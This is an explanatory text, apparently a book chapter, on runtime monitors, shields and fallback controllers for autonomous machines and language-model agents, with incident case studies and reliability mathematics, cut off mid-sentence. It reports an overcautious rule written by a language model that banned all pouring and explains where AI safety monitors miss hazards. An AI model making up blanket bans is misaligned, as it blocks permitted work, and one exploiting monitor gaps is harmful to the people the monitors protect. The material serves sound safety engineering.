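In a task called "gravity", the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could drag it in. The final unshielded policy earned an average reward of 30.35, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the unsafe share to 4.5 per cent and the reward to 19.86. With learned probabilities, about 4 per cent of episodes were unsafe and the reward fell to 8.27. Roughly half of the total loss in reward therefore came from not knowing the probabilities.

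How far the shield looked ahead also mattered a great deal. In a second task, "crossroads", the agent chose between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward, then had to stay on the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
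| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 125 | 5.21 | 2.7% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than one that looked six. By the time the 75-step shield could detect the danger, the agent could no longer change roads.

The 5 per cent threshold didn't always hold either. In a task where an aircraft had to keep its distance from another plane, 8.3 per cent of episodes were still unsafe. The other plane changed altitude at random, so its behaviour took a lot of data to learn, and the shield usually found no action that met the threshold. It then permitted actions nearly as safe as the safest one available. Brorholt and colleagues add that the shield could keep the agent on a mediocre route, because it rated familiar routes as safer than unexplored ones simply because it had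 more data about them. Updating the shield more often increased the share of unsafe episodes in this task, to 12.9 per cent when the program recomputed it every 250 episodes.

Engineers who already have records of a machine's behaviour can compute a shield before the agent acts. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this using worst-case probabilities. The shield's threshold holds with high probability for each decision but does not account for the risk the agent has already taken.

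### Rules for agents driven by language models

Nobody has a list of all the states a kitchen can be in, or of everything a robot directed by a language model might try there. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses handwritten rules instead. Each rule specifies a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the language model to reconsider. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, one rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Checking a rule takes a few milliseconds.

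Wang and colleagues tested 12 such rules on a simulated household robot that received both hazardous and harmless instructions. Without the rules, the robot carried out 78.57 per cent of the instructions that would break or drop something and 28.57 per cent of those that could start a fire. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the same collection of tasks, so the rules might well fail to block a new kind of hazard.

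Rules that a language model wrote were less reliable. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them for the household robot, 95.56 per cent of the tasks they blocked were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96 per cent of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering houseplants. Another did not cover the hazard of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove.

Even a well-written rule differs from a synthesised shield, because the program that enforces the rule has no model of what happens next. Suppose a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that stops the robot at the ten-minute mark would leave it outside the kitchen with the stove still on. A shield with a model in which the walk back takes two minutes would send the robot back after eight, just as the tank's shield blocks the valve above 93 litres. A person could work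 out the eight-minute limit and write it into the rule, but the rule system would not check the calculation, or check that the rules always leave the robot with a safe action.

In *ProbGuard*, the source of the stove example, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) describe a program that estimates the risk of future unsafe behavior. It records an agent's past runs, groups the situations into a small number of states and estimates how often each state follows another. It intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. The researchers tested it on a simulated household robot directed by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model.

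| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it plan again | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

In a driving simulator, a threshold of 30 per cent caused no false alarms on safe runs, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.34 seconds before a collision. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent moved that warning to 23.87 seconds before the collision, but every safe run then set off an alarm.

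ProbGuard's estimate assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, so it can identify an action that keeps the risk low. ProbGuard can predict trouble without establishing that it can be avoided. It also learned from only 30 runs per task. By the researchers' analysis, a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

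### What the model leaves out

A shield's guarantee is exact, but it covers only the model. If the tank's valve wears out and lets in three litres a second instead of two, the shield will still let an agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow three seconds later. The simulated car's shield received information only about which sides of the car were close to a wall, so it could not have protected a pedestrian.

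Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems, and they describe building an accurate model as the main remaining obstacle. Engineers usually simplify the model by keeping only the features that matter for safety, but they then need another program to translate the machine's observations into the model's states. If that program places a robot one square away from its true position, the shield will permit the actions that are safe on the wrong square. Zheng and colleagues warn that for robots that use foundation models, perception errors and hidden objects affect any such symbolic description of the world.

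Sometimes the machine's behaviour contradicts the abstraction, as when the tank gains more water in a second than the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the system, because they require the shield to work only in environments that match the abstraction. In the tank's game, the system can no longer lose after such a contradiction, so the shield permits every action. Engineers can at least treat the contradiction as an alarm and hand control to a fallback controller, provided the fallback doesn't depend on the same faulty description of the tank.

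## Fallback controllers and what counts as a safe state

If the shield on a hot-water tank stops working, closing the inlet valve as a fallback keeps the tank safe only temporarily. It prevents an overflow, but water may keep flowing out, and the tank must not run dry either. If the tank starts with 50 litres and loses at most one litre a second, it stays within its limits for at least 49 seconds, which gives someone time to intervene.

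A fallback controller needs to take the machine to a safe state, which here means one where it can remain without breaking a safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues call a group of such states a *backup set*. For a wheeled robot, the set may contain every place where it can stand still without harming anyone.

### What a fallback needs

Suppose Henry, the care-home robot, has a fallback that parks it in the nearest alcove. This works only if an alcove is free, engineers have verified the parking program, the scanner still detects people along the way, and the battery lasts for the trip. The switch to the fallback also has to happen while all of this is still true. Henry could instead brake on the spot. With brakes that engage when the power fails, this needs no scanner, battery or program, but Henry might stop in front of a fire door.

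Reaching a better final position usually requires more equipment to work, at a time when something has already failed. Engineers can rank several fallbacks for this reason. Rushby describes an old scheme called recovery blocks, in which alternative programs take over when the original fails, though they may do less. Engineers may verify the last alternative to guarantee some safe minimum. Henry would try the alcove first, and brake if the scanner failed or a trolley blocked the way.

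The monitor needs to find out only enough to choose between the fallbacks, and any more precise diagnosis is wasted effort. Rushby's example is Faultfinder, a NASA system for diagnosing jet engines. An engine can fail in many ways, but there are only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce the power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher.

Some fallbacks repair the software instead of moving the machine. A program can retry a calculation, return to an earlier saved state or restart. The system can also switch to a duplicate component, which may help even if both copies run the same software, because their sensor readings and internal states differ slightly. For the Boeing 777 that pitched up near Perth in 2005, Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to another source of air data. Rushby is wary of repairs that one component makes on its own, because they add complexity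 and may not work. A response planned for the whole aircraft can account for what else is happening and which backups are available.

The fallback controller can also fail, possibly without anyone noticing until the system needs it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a component is running, and for sensor values outside a reasonable range.

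### Machines that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe area as a possible backup set, but this works only until the fuel runs out.

A spacecraft can coast in orbit without using fuel. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, one spacecraft must keep a minimum distance from another, the target, which travels in a circular orbit. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the first spacecraft's height above the target and *x*<sub>2</sub> its distance ahead of it. If it moves upwards at *n*·*x*<sub>2</sub>/2 and forwards at −2*n*·*x*<sub>1</sub>, where *n* is 2π divided by the time one orbit takes, it can switch off its engines and will trace an ellipse around the target:

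*x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>²/4 = *b*²

The spacecraft is never closer to the target than *b*, so every ellipse with *b* at or above the minimum distance belongs to the backup set.

A small error in speed can undermine this kind of safe state. Suppose the minimum distance is 100 metres, *b* is 150 metres and an orbit takes 90 minutes. When the spacecraft is directly above the target, it should be moving backwards at about 35 centimetres per second. If it moves one centimetre per second too slowly, the ellipse drifts by about 160 metres per orbit, and about two hours and 36 minutes later the spacecraft passes about 17 metres from the target. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a control law that steers the spacecraft back towards such orbits, so the fallback still depends on working thrusters and position measurements.

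For an aircraft with people on board, circling only postpones the landing. Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands without a pilot's help. It can activate automatically or when a passenger presses a button. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency since certification in May 2020.

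That emergency occurred over Colorado on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft 200 with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure. The Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини reported in *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* that Autoland engaged automatically and picked a runway by its distance and length. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have taken over, but they chose to leave the system in control, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The case shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, but not how the system performs when nobody on board could correct a mistake.

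A robot that lifts patients out of bed may have no single safe state. If its motors lose power and the arms go limp, the patient falls. If the joints lock, the patient hangs in the air until help arrives, which may be tolerable for a minute but not for an hour. Lowering the patient is safe only while the bed is still underneath. Engineers would need a different fallback for each stage of the lift, and enough reserve power to complete it. In some situations, every option wrongs someone, so the choice is partly ethical.

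### The F-16's automatic recovery

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is a fallback for an aircraft that usually has a capable pilot. It is meant to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the student who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 as saying that the usual tunnel vision never appeared, and that the next memory was of waking up and hearing "recover". The instructor called this out at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and a recorded voice in the cockpit was also warning about the altitude. Auto GCAS took control at about the time of the third call. The student woke during the recovery and pulled up harder, so the last part was only partly automatic.

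The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path enters the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. This is its only manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and pilots trust it because they are trained to do the same thing. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses between nine manoeuvres. Designs with several options often wait until only one would still work, then use it just before it is too late.

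One might expect preventing collisions to come first among the requirements, but the designers put it last.

1. *Do no harm.* The recovery must not damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.
2. *Do not interfere.* The recovery must not start during a landing. Pilots can choose the level of protection or switch the system off.
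3. *Prevent collisions.* The system must start a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer, and end it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

This order leaves the aircraft unprotected in some situations where it could crash. For example, the system stays inactive after a navigation failure because it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Doing nothing is a reasonable default while a conscious pilot is flying. On a drone with an unverified primary controller, the same rule would leave that controller flying the aircraft, so the designers would need another fallback that works without the failed part.

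The second requirement also limits how early the system may act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing of the recovery and their own anxiety. Researchers measured the *time available*, which is zero if the recovering aircraft would just scrape the ground. They decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

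The Arizona aircraft descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so at that rate it lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Starting the recovery earlier would have added safety, but it would also have caused more interventions against pilots who were deliberately flying low. During the system's development, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off, which would leave them with no protection. A lift door can tolerate many more false alarms because reopening unnecessarily does little harm.

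Pilots had some grounds for trusting the system. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. But testers arranged those dives, and real ones may involve conditions they did not think to try.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither figure measures how often the system failed to prevent a crash.

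Counting rescues also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The Popular Science article *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a dispute over three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as rescues, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alarm, and the disoriented pilot pulled the jet up. The F-22's version of the software is simpler, using a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Lockheed Martin says it lacked the data for its usual analysis.

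### When the fallback adds to the danger

Rushby cites the display reset on American Airlines flight 903 in May 1997 as an example of a response that may be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to correct. Official records support a milder version of that account. The computers that drew the pilots' main displays monitored how fast the roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed changed. If a value changed implausibly fast, as the roll angle did, the computers restarted and tested themselves for several seconds. The captain said the displays were gone for two to three seconds, and the first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

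The crew still had standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, although Rushby writes that they lost all their instruments. The final finding, reproduced by NTSB Reports (1997), doesn't mention the displays. It attributes the accident to the crew, who let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled and then did not use the proper recovery technique. One passenger suffered a serious injury and a flight attendant a minor one, and there is no evidence that keeping the displays on would have prevented either injury.

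The reset was still a badly chosen fallback, because it protected the pilots from false data by also removing the true data when they needed it most. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that an upset would no longer cause a reset. A response planned for the whole aircraft could have used the active stall warning and the autopilot disconnection as evidence, since they made a violent roll much more believable.

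Flight 903 also shows what can go wrong when automation returns control to people. Both pilots said the automatic throttle was on and set to hold 210 knots, but the flight recorder showed that it was off when they levelled out. The only signs were an amber label on the display and three unlit bars on a button. Several other aircraft flash or sound a warning until the pilots confirm that they have control. The autopilot countered the growing bank until it reached the limit of its authority, then disconnected as the aircraft stalled, returning control to the pilots when the aircraft was hardest to fly.

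A more serious case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran into her. It stopped, and then its fallback made it pull over with her underneath.

Pulling over is often safer than standing in a traffic lane, so the designers had a reason for this response. But Cruise reported in its recall filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal impact, the car should have stayed where it was. An investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, found that the software had also lost track of the woman and misjudged the car's position. The car was already in the lane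 next to the kerb, so moving had little benefit. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The fallback thus depended on the same perception system that had just failed. A human driver can get out and check whether anyone is underneath the car before moving it. Without good evidence that nobody was there, staying still was the better choice.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such crash every three and a half months to three years. An error in a rarely used fallback can therefore be hard to find in testing but still matter for a fleet.

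California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after it happened. Regulators who don't know how a fallback behaved cannot judge whether the rest of the fleet is safe.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. They could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that they should go, and there were so many requests at once that the replies came late.

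Such a queue can grow quickly. If 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, they answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 60 a minute, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits 15 minutes. Hiring enough people for an average day would not solve this, because the power cut affects all the cars at once.

One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can block buses and ambulances. Engineers who verify the fallback only for a single car would miss this problem. They would have to check what happens when the whole fleet uses the fallback at once, and perhaps let the cars proceed cautiously without confirmation when many traffic lights fail. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could drive more decisively.

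### When help comes late or never

A robot on a long deployment will need its fallbacks many times, and stopping is useful only if the robot can start again. About 39 per cent of the STRANDS robots' logged recovery attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, three attempts would free the robot about 78 per cent of the time. Driving the motors harder on carpet worked 6 per cent of the time, so under the same assumption three attempts would free the robot 17 per cent of the time.

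The real chances of recovery after a first failure are probably lower, because whatever stopped one attempt may well stop the next. Reversing twice won't help if a chair is wedged behind the wheels. It makes sense for a robot to try something different each time, as the STRANDS robots did, and to ask people for help before its battery runs low.

The project's researchers treated asking for help as part of normal operation. A run continued if a robot asked someone nearby to push it free, but ended if it needed expert help it had not asked for. This measure is useful to a care home, where a nurse can push a robot but can't debug it. It also means that a robot's independence depends on who is around. If Henry gets stuck at six in the evening with eight hours of battery left, and nobody passes until the morning, its battery will run out at two and it will no longer be able to call for help. A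 good fallback would switch off the motors and most of the computers early to save power for the radio.

Spacecraft *safe modes* follow the same principle. After a serious fault, the spacecraft shuts down equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps itself warm, and waits for instructions from Earth. The mode has to work without help for hours or days, so it usually relies on a small set of simple sensors and programs.

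The loss of contact with SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, shows how a fallback controller can fail when a sensor it relies on is off. In June 1998, the observatory's emergency mode needed a gyroscope that an error in a command sequence had left switched off. The stopped gyroscope indicated no rotation, while a working one correctly showed that the spacecraft was rolling. Ground controllers trusted the stopped gyroscope, concluded that the working one was faulty, and turned it off. SOHO lost control of its orientation, its solar panels no longer faced the Sun, and contact was lost for almost six weeks.

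Waiting can also defeat the purpose of a mission. In July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons spacecraft was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and the spacecraft entered safe mode. Signals took about nine hours to travel to the spacecraft and back. Engineers restored normal operation within three days, but the same fault on the day of the flyby could have lost them most of the observations, because the spacecraft couldn't turn back. To avoid losing observing time during the flyby, they accepted more risk to the spacecraft and used a different mode, in which it would try to fix a fault and carry on with its schedule.

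### What IEEE 7009 asks of designers

In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It sets out methods for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and calls for clear procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system can fail safely. Each system receives a grade on a scale from weak to strong, with instructions for improvement if the grade is too low.

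Grading a fallback is more informative than recording whether one exists. Cruise's taxi had a fallback and used it, but finding its weakness would have required a test that combined the pull-over manoeuvre with a misclassified collision and a person under the car. A test for the San Francisco power cut would have needed a whole fleet and a realistic number of remote workers. A fallback could earn a strong grade on single faults and still fail when two occur together.

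A fallback's success rate is easiest to measure when the failures it handles happen often. The STRANDS robots got stuck so many times that their success rate at recovering is well established, at least for the buildings they worked in. A fallback that a car needs once in ten million miles produces almost no data, so engineers have to create emergencies by feeding the fallback false readings or disabling its sensors in simulation and on test tracks.

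## How much assurance a monitored system gives

The rarity of failures also limits what engineers can learn about a monitored system as a whole. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure condition may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this limit by calculating how many accidents it would allow over the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 possible causes of an accident. If each cause occurs once per billion hours, together they would produce about one accident in the life of the fleet.

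### What testing alone can show

Suppose a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and engineers have no other evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing as

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. The fleet of 100 aircraft would need more than 3,300 years to fly that many hours. Under classical statistics, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour requires about three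 billion failure-free hours.

Running many copies at once is of limited help. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

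Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. The same applies to a robot's controller after retraining.

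Engineers usually have other evidence, such as a development method that has worked before. But if the method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that it fails on the next product is still 8 per cent.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate many more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has eased the problem of test length, but point out that confidence now depends on trusting the simulator and the program that judges the results. For components that act only on particular occasions, called *demands*, Rushby writes in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that testing can support a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per demand.

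### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

A controller and a monitor that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on one demand in a million only if their failures are independent. Some situations are hard for both, so they are likely to fail together more often than that.

Suppose a demand occurs whenever someone steps into Henry's path, and that one in 100 of these encounters takes place in strong glare from a window. In glare, the controller and the monitor each miss the person 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They never miss anyone otherwise. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, but the chance that both fail is

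0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times more than the product suggests. In general, if θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the chances that the two components fail on a particular kind of demand, the chance that both fail on a random demand is

pfd<sub>A</sub> × pfd<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Here pfd is the probability of failure on demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same demands tend to be difficult for both components. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly all of the risk.

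Having separate teams write the two programs does not remove the covariance between their failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, which ran on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

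Engineers also cannot measure the covariance when it is small enough to be acceptable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three per 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

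### A monitor that might never fail

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for systems in which one of the two components is very simple. The idea came from work in the early 1990s on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down.

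A regulator might accept that the secondary system is probably free of design faults, but not that it certainly is. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component *possibly perfect*, where perfect means that it will never fail critically, however long it operates. They judge perfection against the safety properties of the whole system rather than the component's detailed requirements, because those requirements are often wrong.

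Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex component A fails on a random demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple component B is not perfect. Then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

If A handles the demand correctly, the system does not fail. If A fails and B is perfect, B prevents system failure. In the remaining case, A fails and B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

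A's failure on a given demand and the presence of a flaw in B are independent once *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known. Whether B has a flaw is fixed for as long as B exists, so a failure of A on one demand doesn't make a flaw in B more likely. Glare also no longer invalidates multiplying the two probabilities, because a monitor that misses people in glare already counts as imperfect, and the proof assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everyone the controller misses.

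A given program either has a critical flaw or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting the probability *p*<sub>B</sub> by imagining all the programs that similar developers might have written for the same task with the same methods. *p*<sub>B</sub> is then the probability that a program picked from this collection has a critical flaw.

In practice, assessors don't know either number and have to estimate both, and their estimates may be linked. If they see A fail in a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby gather all such shared doubts into a third number, *C*, and assume that if a shared fault exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes approximately

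*C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. With *C* at 0.00001, *P*<sub>A</sub> at 0.001 and *P*<sub>B</sub> at 0.01, it comes to 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. British guidance for nuclear power recommends claiming no less than 0.00001 for shared causes. At that value, even two superb components could not bring the bound down to the one in ten million that Sizewell B's protection system needed.

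Another method avoids *C* by working with levels of confidence. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for *p*<sub>B</sub>, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The other 15 per cent still matters a great deal, because the assessor has not limited how high the failure probabilities might be if the claims are false. In a similar example, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, start with 95 per cent confidence in each of two strong claims and find that the expected failure probability could still be as high as 5 per cent. If the assessor also rules out very high failure probabilities, that bound drops to about one in 200,000.

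### From one demand to five years

A braking monitor on Henry fits this pattern, because either the controller or the monitor can stop the robot. Suppose the controller fails to stop for one person in 1,000, and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of containing a critical flaw. The bound on harmful failures is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 encounters.

If people step into Henry's path ten times a day, there will be 18,250 encounters in five years. Treating them as independent gives a chance of at least one harmful failure of

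1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>18,250</sup> ≈ 17%

This calculation is wrong because it treats the monitor as having a fresh 1 per cent chance of being flawed at every encounter. Whether the monitor is flawed is settled once, when engineers finish building it. In five years the controller will fail about 18 times. If the monitor is perfect, which is 99 per cent likely, it will catch all of these failures. If it is flawed, it may miss them all. The chance of at least one harmful failure is therefore at most about 1 per cent, whether over five years or 50.

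The expected number of harmful failures is the same in both calculations, at most 0.18 in five years, but they would now all occur in the 1 per cent of cases in which the monitor is flawed. This matters for a company with 1,000 such robots, all running the same monitor. The chance that a flaw in the monitor ever allows harm is still at most 1 per cent. If the monitor is flawed, however, the robots could have ten harmful failures a day, though the company would find out quickly.

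The 1 per cent figure also covers only one version of the monitor. If engineers release a new version every year, each with its own 1 per cent chance of a critical flaw, the five-year bound rises to almost 5 per cent. They can retrain the controller much more freely than they can change the monitor, provided that *p*<sub>A</sub> does not get worse.

One might expect years of successful operation to reduce the 1 per cent. But a clean record is what one would see from a perfect monitor and also from one that fails once in ten million demands. Zhao and colleagues had found earlier that, under cautious assumptions, even an unlimited number of successful tests might not raise confidence in perfection at all. Building on an observation by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, they therefore replaced perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure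 probability below some tiny number ε. The bound for one demand becomes

ε × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

where *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years has 100 demands, so with ε at one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99 per cent chance of never failing. Henry has far more demands and would need an ε of about one in 1.8 million. The five-year bound would then be about 2 per cent instead of 1, but testing could now reduce it.

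The monitor would need extensive testing. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which ε is one in a million and the development process very probably produces perfect programs at least 90 per cent of the time. The bound on the chance that the monitor is not quasi-perfect starts at 10 per cent and falls to 4.7 per cent after 1,000 demands without failure, 2.5 per cent after 100,000, and about one in a million after ten million. If the process produces perfect programs only 22 per cent of the time, the bound is still 74 per cent after 100,000 demands.

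### A perfect monitor for the wrong rule

The 1 per cent covers only harm caused by breaking the monitored rule. Suppose the monitor makes Henry brake whenever a person comes too close in front of it. A resident leaning on Henry for support could fall when it brakes, even though the monitor worked as intended.

Let *w* be the probability that the rule misses some kind of harm that Henry will in fact cause during those five years. If this doubt is independent of the doubt about the code, the chance of at least one harmful failure is at most

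*w* + (1 − *w*) × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The table gives this bound for a monitor with a 1 per cent chance of a critical flaw and for one with a 0.01 per cent chance.

| Chance that the rule misses something that matters | Bound with *p*<sub>B</sub> = 1% | Bound with *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.01% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 30.01% |

If *w* is 30 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, making the code a hundred times more trustworthy lowers the bound by less than one percentage point, while halving *w* lowers it by about 15 percentage points.

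Littlewood and Rushby's *C* includes doubts about the safety requirements. A value of 0.00001 may be defensible for a reactor, which is required to shut down when a few physical quantities leave their normal range. No comparably short list covers what can go wrong between a robot and a care home resident, and rules about ethical conduct are likely to have even more gaps.

Littlewood and Rushby examine two aircraft incidents, both of which came from monitoring the wrong property. On American Airlines flight 903, the monitor that blanked the pilots' displays worked as designed. It treated implausible data as a sign of a computer fault, but that sign was unreliable during a violent upset. Littlewood and Rushby see little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor when the property it checks is such a poor indicator.

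The designers of the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in its engine tanks had probably let the main fuel computers override the backup low-fuel warning to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. They recommend choosing which properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole aircraft.

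### Needless interventions and shared parts

Sizewell B's two systems wait for an emergency, but an aircraft's flight controller acts all the time, and its monitor can only raise an alarm. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability per demand with a rate per hour:

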